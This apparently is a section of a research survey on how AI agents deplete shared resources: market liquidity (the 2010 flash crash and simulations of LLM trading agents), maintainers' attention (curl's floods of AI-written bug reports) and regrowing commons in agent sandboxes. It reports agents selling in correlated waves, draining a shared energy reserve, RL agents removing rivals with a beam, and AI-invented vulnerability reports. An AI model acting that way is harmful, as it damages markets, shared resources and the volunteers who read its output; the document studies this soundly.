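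In GovSim, a fish stock recovers most slowly when it is nearly gone. A lake with 50 tons left gains 50, and a lake with 10 tons left gains 10. The order book in the Obizhaeva–Wang model instead recovers in proportion to what is missing, so a 50-cent price displacement shrinks by 25 cents in the first minute and a 10-cent one by only five. The book in this model therefore can't collapse, however hard the agents sell.

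That holds only while other traders keep returning. The stock in an order book is their willingness to quote prices, and they can cancel their orders as soon as they get nervous. Unlike fish in a lake, liquidity can vanish before anyone consumes it. *Self-exciting price impact via negative resilience in stochastic order books* (2021) allows for this by letting the recovery rate turn negative, so that a displacement grows by itself for a time instead of fading.

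### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case comes from an earlier generation of automated trading programs, which followed fixed rules and did not use language models. It began in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was then worth about $50,000. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the American futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), reconstructs the day.

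Markets were already uneasy about European government debt. According to the report's executive summary, the stock of offers to buy E-minis had fallen by more than half, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

The fund's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, though the fund had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second, probably bought the first batch. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, and the price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

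From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, passing the same positions back and forth, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while the price was rising.

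A second crisis occurred in individual shares. Many firms that normally quote prices had programmed their systems to stop after sharp price moves. Staff then had to decide whether the prices were real and how much risk to take. Some firms offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and many left the market. Sell orders were then matched with "stub quotes", token offers far from the market price that firms kept in the book to satisfy a duty to quote. Some shares sold for a cent. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades made furthest from those prices.

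In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the E-mini trades of more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before. They classified the 16 busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders. This group accounted for about a third of ordinary trading volume but never held more than roughly 4,000 contracts, and its trading pattern did not change when prices fell. The E-mini market did not require traders to quote prices. This group's part in the shortage therefore came less from a change in behaviour than from an existing limit on how much it would hold. A market can have high trading volume even when its regular intermediaries can absorb only a small part of a large sale.

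### How far language models trade today

Machine-learning programs account for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets, according to the European Central Bank bulletin *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). Most of these programs are not language-model agents. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in the speech *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms had so far used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

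Small investors have moved faster. In September 2026 the American broker Robinhood offered agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). A customer can tell an agent to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. Each agent has its own account, and the customer can cap its trades or require approval for each trade. More than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents since May.

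Roberts wrote that agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day, but TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) describes the same figure as tool queries. A query may only look up a price, so the figure doesn't show how much agents trade. When agents trade may matter more for liquidity than how much. If thousands of customers ask for a morning check with similar conditions, their orders could arrive together, like those of the ten agents above.

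### Tests of correlated selling

Central banks worry about such herding, but they have published more warnings than measurements. The Bank of England is simulating AI agents that might deepen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, warned in June that shared models, data and providers could push institutions to act alike in a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

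Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how such selling could affect a simulated market. They first showed three language models market situations and recorded whether each would buy, sell or hold. When there was no news, GPT-5.6-luna never traded. After a 6% fall, DeepSeek-v4-flash sold in 89% of cases where its position was already losing money. Gemini-3.5-flash sometimes bought and sometimes sold after falls.

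Wang and Saxena then built simple agents that traded with these probabilities. Each held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below the share's true value of $100, but sales moved the price up to five times as much when the market became volatile. The researchers added two waves of outside selling, the larger one modelled on 2010. With 400 agents, the average deepest falls were:

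| Agents in the market | Smaller wave | 2010-sized wave |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 6.7% | 17.3% |

The DeepSeek agents nearly doubled the larger crash without communicating. When they decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the crash deepened to 35.9% because they sold into the fall sooner. But all 400 agents use the same model and hold the same thinly traded stock. Robinhood's 150,000 accounts could easily include 400 that hold the same popular stock, but a popular stock also has a much deeper order book. The result is good evidence for the mechanism and for large differences between models, but a regulator can't use it to predict how far a real price would fall.

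Using different models may not remove the problem. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each decision that the gap between price and value explained. What remained was more alike between more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them. If N models each have variance σ² in this remainder, and ρ now stands for the average correlation between them, then

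variance of the group's average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as more models join. Ross and colleagues estimated the second term at 0.010, about half the variance of a single model, so even a very large and varied group would cancel out only about half of that variance.

In a different experiment, described in the ECB bulletin, language models herded less than older algorithms. Investors in the game decide whether to withdraw from a fund that may fail if too many leave. Q-learning programs all withdrew even when the fund was sound, because each past failure had taught them to avoid staying. Language models never withdrew from a sound fund. When the fund's condition was middling, though, identical models with identical instructions guessed differently about what the others would do and split unpredictably between staying and withdrawing.

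### Do more automated traders deepen the market?

The argument for automated trading is that it adds trading partners and that programs can correct a wrong price quickly. Ross and colleagues found support for the second claim. They replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language models that received a sound estimate of a share's value. The more traders they replaced, the closer the price stayed to that value. When every model also read commentary claiming the estimate was 25–30% too high, the effect reversed, and pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

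This simulation can't show whether the models deepen the market, because it includes a market maker, a trader who always offers both to buy and to sell, with a fixed spread of 0.5%, but in 2010 many such traders left the market. The E-mini data partly support the optimists, because about half of the high-frequency traders' ordinary volume came from orders they had left waiting in the book, which added depth until someone accepted them. An agent that follows the instruction to immediately buy $200 of Ford shares adds volume but uses up depth. The effect of more agents therefore depends on whether they post offers and keep them in the book when prices fall.

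### Pauses, quoting duties and message limits

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading after a sharp price move. During the five-second pause in 2010, traders could still submit, change and cancel orders, but the exchange didn't execute any. Trading then reopened with an auction that set a single starting price. The pause works a little like a closed fishing season, except that liquidity recovers because traders return, which can take seconds.

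After the crash, the SEC worked with exchanges to introduce a rule that pauses trading in any share whose price moves too far. In Wang and Saxena's model of the current rule for shares in large companies, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. In their simulation, the rule reduced the crash with DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%, still well above the 9.2% without agents.

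A faster rule removed the agents' effect entirely. It froze their new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall within one minute, without querying the model. It also caused false alarms, stopping 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times per calm hour. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls far enough, turned 400 of 450 simulated shocks into price falls of more than half, because each sale triggered the next.

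The effect of a trading pause depends on who has to stop. The simulated freeze applied only to the agents, while the buyers who supported the price kept trading. In 2010, the firms' private pauses removed the buyers and left sell orders in the market. A rule that protects each agent from loss can therefore drain the shared liquidity if those agents supply it.

Some exchanges also require designated firms to quote prices continuously. *Agentic Trading* (2026) lists this duty among the rules for markets with AI agents and notes that too much regulation can reduce liquidity. The stub quotes of 2010 show that a firm can formally meet such a duty with prices too far from the market price to be useful.

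Message limits cap how many orders, changes and cancellations a trader may send, or charge for the excess. They protect the exchange's computers much as an API's rate limit protects a server. But a firm that quotes buy and sell prices for 100 stocks and updates each price ten times a second sends 2,000 messages a second. Under a cap of 500, it would have to quote fewer stocks or update its prices less often. It might then widen its spread to avoid losses on outdated prices, so a limit strict enough to stop a flood of orders could also reduce liquidity.

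### Simulating a market that can empty

A sandbox for liquidity needs an order book that agents can both fill and use up. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) comes close, with anonymous offers that the market matches by price and then by time of arrival. However, only one randomly chosen agent can place an order at each step, so the simulation can't test correlated selling, where many agents sell together before the book has had a chance to refill.

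Agents should also supply the liquidity, with limits on what they can hold and the freedom to cancel their offers. If liquidity instead recovered at a fixed rate, the experiment would leave out the main risk. Some agents should act within milliseconds and others after minutes of reasoning, and their holdings and instructions should vary. Researchers could then switch circuit breakers, quoting duties and message limits on and off, and measure the spread, the depth and the time a price takes to recover.

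GovSim's finding about a greedy newcomer probably holds, at least in direction, for a large seller that ignores the price, as the mutual fund's program did. Its findings about restraint need more care to apply, because a seller that waits leaves offers to buy for others, as a fishing agent leaves fish, but a buyer that holds back reduces the stock of those offers. Discussion among agents can help or harm the market, since agents that can agree to spread out their sales can also agree on prices, as bidders in an auction can.

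## Human attention

Agents also share the time of the people who read their messages, including software maintainers, peer reviewers, recruiters, officials and anyone with an email address. The time people spend reading a public inbox is a common-pool resource, because anyone can write to the inbox and an hour spent on one message leaves less for the rest. Advertisers pay to show people a message, but sending an email or a bug report is usually free. Readers can also stop reading, just as nervous traders can cancel their offers.

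### Cheap to send, slow to check

A language model can write a bug report in seconds, and the recipient's server can store it at almost no cost, but a person may need hours to find out whether the bug exists. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, quoted an example from Contrast Security in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). An AI scan of a business program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take engineers 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast Security sells security products and chose the half-hour figure itself, but even at one minute per finding the review would cost over $4,000.

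Suppose a maintainer can review 12 reports a week. If 10 arrive and 2 of them are valid, the maintainer finds both. If 40 arrive, still with 2 valid ones, and the maintainer picks 12 at random, then on average

valid reports found = 2 × 12/40 = 0.6

In nearly half of such weeks the maintainer finds neither. The queue grows by the 28 unread reports each week unless somebody discards some. Better reports wouldn't end the shortage of attention. If 20 of the 40 were valid, the maintainer would find 6 on average and leave 14 real problems unread.

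### Two floods at curl

In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week. Its security team had seven members, and several of them usually spent hours to days assessing each report, as Stenberg explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Projects investigate security reports before other work, so a false one also delays new features and ordinary bug fixes. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how open-source projects govern AI contributions, lists this pressure among maintainers' main concerns.

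From April 2019, curl's bug bounty paid people who reported genuine vulnerabilities. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg wrote that it had paid over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities. In earlier years more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Some reports described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. The average reward was about $1,150, so a sender who was right once in twenty reports could still expect about $57 per report, far more than it costs to generate one. curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

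The invented reports had practically stopped by the spring, though perhaps not because the bounty ended. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg mainly credited better AI tools, since countless other projects saw the same change. Accurate reports then arrived in greater numbers than the invented ones had. According to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, curl received a report every 50 hours on average in 2025 and one a day in 2026. In the *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026, Stenberg wrote that curl had received 18 reports on one day in May, as many as it would have received in two months two years earlier.

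The curl team received about ten reports a day for several days in October, 20 times the rate of September 2025, according to the *Daniel's week* email of 24 October 2026. In response, the team began moving less serious vulnerabilities from a private tracker to a public one on 26 October, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Stenberg acknowledged in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that each report would take as much work as before, and that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit a flaw.

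### Reports worth reading

Ignoring everything that involves AI would leave curl's users less safe. Stenberg wrote in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026) that AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and that probably a dozen or more of their findings were confirmed vulnerabilities. One release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug*. The AI security company AISLE had found six of them, including one that had been in the code since March 2001.

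In November, curl received a large batch from a scanner that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. curl had signed up for the service, and on 5 November an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers' verdicts appear in Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---:|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

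The scanner found something that needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases, but its severity ratings were usually wrong. Stenberg spread the reports over several days to soften the effect on the team. Two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing, and Stenberg was wondering whether to stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial. Users had never run into most of these bugs, so a maintainer who fixes them first may be neglecting problems that users have noticed.

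### Code hosts, textbooks and other inboxes

Maintainers also have to review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. In February 2026, GitHub, the largest code host, began letting projects turn pull requests off or accept them only from approved collaborators (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June it added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). In October, curl lowered its own cap to two per contributor after a steep rise in changes made with AI, some of which their senders did not seem to understand.

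The computer scientist Donald Knuth pays readers at least $2.56 for each new mistake they find in his books, a tradition more than 50 years old. In November 2026, he announced that reports sent after the 25th would have to wait until he had updated the relevant book's list of known errors. Spot checks had shown that most reports from recent weeks repeated errors someone else had already sent in, according to CafeF's *AI khiến huyền thoại lập trình phải kêu cứu*. Even if each reader sent only one careful letter, Knuth still had to check them all.

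Peer reviewers, recruiters and officials face similar queues but have different options for reducing them. A recruiter can delete applications unread, at the risk of missing a good candidate. A journal editor can reject a paper at once, but each paper that goes on to review takes the time of several volunteers. An official legally required to answer every letter can't discard 28 out of 40. The arithmetic of the queue applies to all these groups, but curl's figures don't show how overloaded each one is.

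### Agents, or people with a chatbot

Curl knew that a program had sent the findings from Anthropic's scanner, but a project usually can't tell whether a report came from a program or a person. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. The clues were the language, length and detail of the text, which look the same whether an agent worked alone or a person pasted in a model's output.

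It is also difficult to tell which contributions to other projects came from AI. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) separates bugs that AI found from bugs that people found and AI helped describe, but a person may still have submitted a bug that AI found. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), contributors had labelled their own work as AI-generated in only 0.4% of the pull requests examined. When curl added a form asking reporters to declare AI use, people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting that they used AI, according to the Linux news site LWN.

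Many cases probably fall in between. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (2026), a maintainer named Neil describes people who ask Claude to list interesting projects, find problems in them and submit fixes, so that their GitHub profiles impress employers. Neil suspects this is common but has no figures. In such cases, the person decides to send something and the agent decides most of the rest.

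Sandbox experiments on agents' restraint apply to maintainers' attention only when the agent chooses whether to send a report. If a person makes that choice, a more considerate model may write a better report, but it won't necessarily reduce the number of reports maintainers receive.

### How readers give up

If nobody writes to a maintainer for an hour, that hour can't be saved for a busier week, just as idle processor time can't. But maintainers' willingness to spend time on messages can run down and recover. From 1 July to 3 August 2026, curl accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the maintainers felt relieved within days, and that they returned to reviewing features and neglected code.

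At one report a day, about 33 might have been waiting when the channel reopened. According to the *Daniel's week* email of 8 August 2026, only seven arrived in the first week, which is no more than usual. Perhaps the senders had moved on to other projects, or the slowdown was temporary. The maintainers' rest did not last, and by October Stenberg described all the key maintainers as overloaded again. A pause can restore readers' energy, but they will lose it again if reports keep arriving faster than they can assess them.

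Some maintainers who leave open-source projects don't come back. Burnout is now the top concern of maintainers on large projects, according to a Linux Foundation survey cited in Zorz's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) argues that projects which shut out strangers also lose the newcomers who would have replaced departing maintainers. The supply of attention could then keep shrinking even after the AI slop stops, because fewer people remain to train newcomers.

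Readers who distrust every sender can also drive away the good ones and end up with a worse queue. In May, the security researcher Shubham Shah complained that some organisations now took far longer to review genuine reports and treated a contributor of ten years like a stranger. Shah did not expect to keep sending them high-quality research, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

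Some evidence suggests such distrust. *Copilot or Culprit?* found that maintainers took 0.93 fewer actions on a report when AI had discovered the bug, and 0.46 more when a person had discovered it and AI helped with the report. Maintainers may doubt AI-found bugs, or they may have less to do about bugs that no user has encountered.

### Deposits, invitations and AI triage

A deposit makes careless reporting expensive. Suppose a project charges $20 per report and refunds it if the report is valid. Someone who sends 50 reports, of which 5% are valid, loses $950 on average. A careful researcher who sends one report with an even chance of being right loses $10 on average. Deciding what counts as valid is difficult. If only confirmed vulnerabilities counted, Anthropic's scanner would have forfeited 40 deposits, or $800, even though 36 of those findings were real bugs.

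curl considered an entrance fee and decided against it. Stenberg's objections were that international payments are a burden to administer, that refunds and complaints would add work, and that a fee would put off some people who had found real problems. A deposit would shut out people without money to spare or a way to pay from their country. It would hardly trouble a company that wanted its scanner's results in front of maintainers.

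Filtering by reputation doesn't burden honest senders, but newcomers have no reputation yet. It also works badly when people can change their names. When the curl project banned reporters, they could open new accounts the next day. GitHub's pull request cap has the same weakness, since 20 accounts with two pull requests each can still fill a queue with 40. The cap does make contributors choose which changes to submit first, as GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* argues. Projects can also exempt people they trust.

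A stricter rule is to accept pull requests only from invited people, as the terminal program Ghostty does, according to heise's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop*. This protects the maintainers' time but shuts out users with no connection to the project who happen to find and fix a bug, as Hackaday's *What About The Droid Attack On The Repos?* (2026) points out. Trusting the sender also doesn't guarantee that a contribution is safe. The malicious code in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from accounts that projects already trusted, according to Chiang's *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026).

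Another approach is to demand evidence. GitHub's own bounty programme now requires a working demonstration of each flaw, which excludes people who notice a problem but lack the skill to exploit it. AI has made demonstrations easier to produce, so they reveal less about the sender's effort than they used to, and someone still has to check them. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers (instructions or code that make a bug appear) and 5.14% of other reproducers.

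AI triage uses a model to sort reports before a person reads them. In the earlier example, suppose a filter passes 90% of valid reports and 20% of invalid ones. Of the 40 reports, it passes an average of 1.8 valid and 7.6 invalid ones. The maintainer can usually read them all and finds about 1.8 valid reports instead of 0.6. However, the filter occasionally rejects a valid report, and the sender may never learn why. A filter could also favour fluent writing over a clumsy account of a serious flaw, and senders could run the same filter themselves and revise a bad report until it passed.

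Automation works better where a machine can check the result. curl runs about 200 automated jobs on each pull request before a person has to review it. Deciding whether a bug is a security risk is harder, and the 36 bugs the scanner misjudged suggest that a similar model used for triage would let too many reports through.

### Building a sandbox for attention

A sandbox that models human attention needs a reader who has a fixed number of hours each week and whose willingness to keep reading changes over months. Reading useless reports should reduce that willingness, while rest and useful reports should restore it. The reader should be able to ignore a sender, close the inbox for a while or leave for good, and newcomers should sometimes become readers. Researchers should count the valid problems that get fixed and check whether anyone is still reading at the end.

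In a sandbox, reports have to differ in value, and agents should be uncertain about the value of their own. Agents should be able to spend effort checking a report before they send it, and some should earn a reward for every acceptance, as bounty hunters did. Several agents should also be able to find the same bug. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained in May that people using the same tools were flooding its security list with duplicates, so a sandbox that gives every agent a different bug would miss much of the problem.

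GovSim's finding about restraint applies only partly to human attention. An agent that halves its catch helps the lake whichever fish it leaves. If every sender in the example withheld half of its reports at random, 20 would arrive, one of them valid on average. The maintainer would have a shorter backlog but would still find 0.6 valid reports on average. For the maintainer to find more, agents must hold back the reports most likely to be wrong or already known.

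Discussion could let agents compare findings and send one report instead of ten. This would differ from discussion in the fishery, where agents agreed on how much to take. It would also carry a risk that the fishery discussions didn't, because an agent that describes an unfixed vulnerability to strangers may be telling someone who wants to exploit it.

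## How the resources run down and recover

How much agents gain by holding back depends on how the resource recovers. An hourly request quota refills on schedule, no matter who used it up, but a maintainer worn out by bad reports may need a month's rest or may leave for good. Four recovery rules cover the sandboxes and the six real resources. In the formulas below, S is the stock at the start of a round, x is the total that agents take, and L = S − x is what they leave.

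### Regrowth

In GovSim, whatever the agents leave doubles, up to the capacity K:

next stock = min{ K, 2L }

Other sandboxes use logistic growth, a standard rule from fisheries economics. The stock grows slowly when little is left, and slowly again as it nears its capacity:

next stock = L + rL(1 − L/K)

Here r is the growth rate. The stock L grows most when it is at half its capacity K, as *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) notes for its own logistic commons. At L = K/2 the increase is rK/4, which is the most a group can take every round without running the stock down. For a reserve with K = 60 and r = 0.611, that is 9.17 a round, or 15% of capacity. GovSim's lake can yield 50% of its capacity a round, so its fish recover unusually fast.

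Under the logistic formula, even a tiny stock eventually recovers if everyone leaves it alone. It collapses permanently only if the agents take everything or it falls below a cut-off, such as GovSim's 5 tons. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), agents share a resource such as a forest, with a growth rate of r = 2. If they all cooperate, they take half the forest and it grows back fully by the next round. If they all defect, they take the whole forest and it never grows back.

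### Growth from nearby stock

In the Commons Harvest games, recovery depends on where the remaining stock is. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, had agents move around a map collecting apples. At each step, an apple grows back on an empty spot with a probability p that depends on n, the number of apples close by:

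- p = 0 if n = 0
- p = 0.01 if n is 1 or 2
- p = 0.05 if n is 3 or 4
- p = 0.1 if n is 5 or more

An empty spot with five apples nearby takes 10 steps on average to regrow its apple, and a spot with one nearby takes 100. A spot with none nearby stays empty until the game restarts after 1,000 steps. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) uses a later version in which apples grow back more slowly, with a probability per step of 0.001 next to a single apple and 0.025 next to three or more.

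*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) divides the apples into separate patches. Agents that take the last apple in a patch lose that patch for the rest of the game, even if the others are full, so the total stock is a poor guide to recovery. For example, suppose 30 apples are left across ten patches of six spots each. The 2017 probabilities give an average of 1.5 new apples per step if every patch has three apples, but none if five patches are full and five are bare.

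Perolat and colleagues' agents learned by trial and error over thousands of games and were not language models. An agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably. In groups, the agents left plenty of apples for about 900 games because they were still bad at collecting them. As they improved, they stripped the map early, and at the worst point they gathered less than half as many apples per game as when they had moved at random.

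Yields rose again after about 1,500 games because the agents had learned to fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps, which left fewer agents harvesting at any moment. They had not learned restraint. When only one of twelve agents had the beam, it defended a territory and kept the apples growing there while the others depleted the rest of the map. All these agents also got a fresh map every game, whereas the users of a real fishery or software project that collapses permanently can't go back and apply what they learned to it.

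### Resets, and people who come back

A reset adds a fixed amount R at each scheduled time, up to a capacity C:

next stock = min{ C, L + R }

For a quota that refills completely every hour, R equals C. A token bucket adds a little at a time.

Where people supply the resource, recovery depends on whether they are willing to return. A simple sketch of this rule counts the people active in each period:

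next V = V − qV + s(M − V)

V is the number of people currently reading reports or posting offers to trade, and M is the number who might. Each period, a fraction q of the active people leaves and a fraction s of the absent ones comes back. The leaving rate q rises with the load on each person, so higher demand causes more people to leave.

Suppose ten reviewers share 100 reports a month, and a fifth of them quit whenever they get more than ten each. If 110 reports arrive one month, each reviewer gets 11, and two quit. If nobody has come back by the next month, 100 reports give the remaining eight 12.5 each, and more quit. To stop the losses, senders would have to cut their reports to 80, although ten reviewers could handle 100. The time people take to return varies. Traders came back within seconds after the trading pause in 2010, but some maintainers never do.

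### Which rule each resource follows

| Resource | What recovers quickly | What may recover slowly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| API quotas | The allowance, by reset each second, hour or month | Work lost when requests fail |
| Computing capacity | Machine time, which is new every hour | The queue, which shrinks only when demand falls |
| Web bandwidth | The connection, once traffic stops | Readers, editors and donors |
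| Auctions | Advertising slots, with each page view | Suppliers who give up bidding |
| Market liquidity | Offers, while traders stay | Traders' willingness to post offers |
| Human attention | Working hours, which are new each week | Maintainers' willingness to read |

None of the technical resources regrows like GovSim's lake. The groups of people behind some of them come closest, since editors attract other editors and maintainers train newcomers. Volunteer software projects also resemble the patches in Commons Harvest, because a project that has lost its last maintainer has nobody to train a successor, even if other projects have plenty of maintainers.

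### The same requests to a lake and a bucket

Suppose five agents each ask for 15 units a round, or 75 units a round between them, for 12 rounds. They draw either on a GovSim fishery or on a bucket that holds 100 units and refills by 50 each round. Both resources start full.

In the fishery, the agents take 75 tons and leave 25, which double to 50. They take all 50 in the second month, leaving no fish to reproduce. The bucket also has 25 left after the first round, but it refills to 75, so it can meet the second round's requests in full. From then on it provides 50 a round.

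| Round | Fishery, 75 requested | Bucket, 75 requested | Either one, 50 requested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 3 to 12, each | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 125 | 650 | 600 |

The agents raise their total catch from 125 to 600 in the fishery by limiting themselves to 50 units a round. With the bucket, the same restraint lowers their total by 50 units, because they never use its starting reserve. An experiment that scored agents on restraint would rank both groups equally, even though the second group's restraint achieved nothing.

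### What agents can still lose under a reset

From the third round, the bucket serves 50 of the 75 requests, and the agents can affect which 50. If it serves them in order of arrival, three agents may get all 15 of their requests each, the fourth gets five and the fifth gets none. If each agent has five urgent requests worth 10 points each and ten routine ones worth 1 point each, that split yields at most 230 points. If each agent instead sends only ten requests, with the urgent ones first, all 50 are served and the total is 275.

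Agents that share a resource are often bad at putting more valuable work first. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiments with a shared test machine, teams completed the more valuable change first in only 19–49% of the pairs they merged, while a single coordinating agent did so in 97–100%. Machine time renews every minute, so the teams didn't deplete it, but they used much of it in the wrong order.

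Retries can do more damage than a bad order. Suppose the bucket counted failed requests as use, as in OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, and subtracted each refusal from the next refill. It would refuse 25 requests in round three, so round four would open with 25 permits instead of 50. The agents would ask for 75 again, and the 50 refusals would cancel the next refill. They would get 225 units in total and nothing after the fourth round, so a limit of 50 a round would now yield 375 more units. Unlike a dead lake, the bucket would still recover after one round without requests.

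Failed requests can also waste work that agents have already done. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HiveMind*, started 11 coding agents on one API key. Three failed partway through, each after using about 45,000 tokens. The researchers think all 11 would have finished if the agents had started five seconds apart, but did not test this. Two of the three lost their connection and the third got a gateway error, so none failed because of a rate-limit refusal. All the traffic also went through one network proxy, which may have been the bottleneck.

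The researchers then built a program that queues the agents' requests and handles retries for the whole group. On a simulated API with 10 to 50 agents, 73% to 100% of agents failed without the program, and at most 18% failed with it. The simulated agents seem to have had no retries of their own, whereas OpenAI's software libraries retry automatically, so the benefit in practice is probably smaller. On two real servers running small local models, all ten agents finished with or without the program.

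### An energy reserve that agents drained

*Draining the Energy Commons* reports the most detailed test of when agents overuse a regrowing resource. Four agents each act for a household that generates electricity by day and needs it at night. Each household has a daytime surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and a night-time demand of 10 kWh, 3 kWh of which it can switch off. If nobody switches anything off, each household needs 2.75 kWh from a shared reserve, or 11 kWh in total. The reserve holds 60 kWh, starts half full and regrows by the logistic rule. Heavy use also reduces its capacity.

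Each round, an agent decides how much surplus to store in its own battery, how much to give to the reserve, how much to draw from it and how much demand to switch off. If the reserve runs short, every agent gets the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the grid at a high price. The agents can't communicate or see what the others took, but they can see the reserve's level and expected inflow. They are told to keep their own household supplied for as long as the run lasts. They are also warned that heavy use harms everyone's future supply, but they are not asked to protect the reserve.

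The researchers compared demand with the most that the reserve can regrow in a round:

demand-to-yield ratio = total demand on the reserve ÷ (rK/4)

They kept demand at 11 kWh and changed only the growth rate to get ratios of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. They ran each setting ten times with each of three models. Each run used four copies of the same model and lasted 24 rounds. The table gives the reserve's average shortfall below half its capacity, the level at which it regrows fastest. Zero means it never fell below that level, and 1 would mean it was always empty.

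| Model | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when demand was within the maximum yield but overused it when demand was higher. When demand was 1.2 times the maximum yield, the reserve ran almost empty in 29 of 30 runs. The agents bore the cost themselves, making at least 93% of their grid purchases in the second half of the run. They failed in the same way when regrowth was faster and demand was proportionally higher. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no clear difference to the other two models.

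The agents could have avoided this. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve can regrow 9.17 kWh a round, so total demand is 1.83 kWh too high. If each household had cut its use by about half a kilowatt-hour a round, the reserve would have kept up, at least while its capacity was undamaged. But in the hardest fishery in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, the catch could not support all five agents. Letting agents write their own rules gave no advantage there, although it raised the survival rate of whole groups by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant.

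To interpret the draining, the researchers computed two benchmarks. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four households to give the group the best service over time. In the second, called open access, each household chooses what is best for itself. Both benchmarks weight each round γ times as much as the one before. With γ = 0.95, service ten rounds ahead counts for 60% of service now, and even the selfish households preserve the reserve. With γ = 0.90, it counts for 35%, and the selfish households drain the reserve. The models' shortfalls match those of selfish households with γ between 0.90 and 0.92, so the researchers describe the agents as behaving like impatient optimisers.

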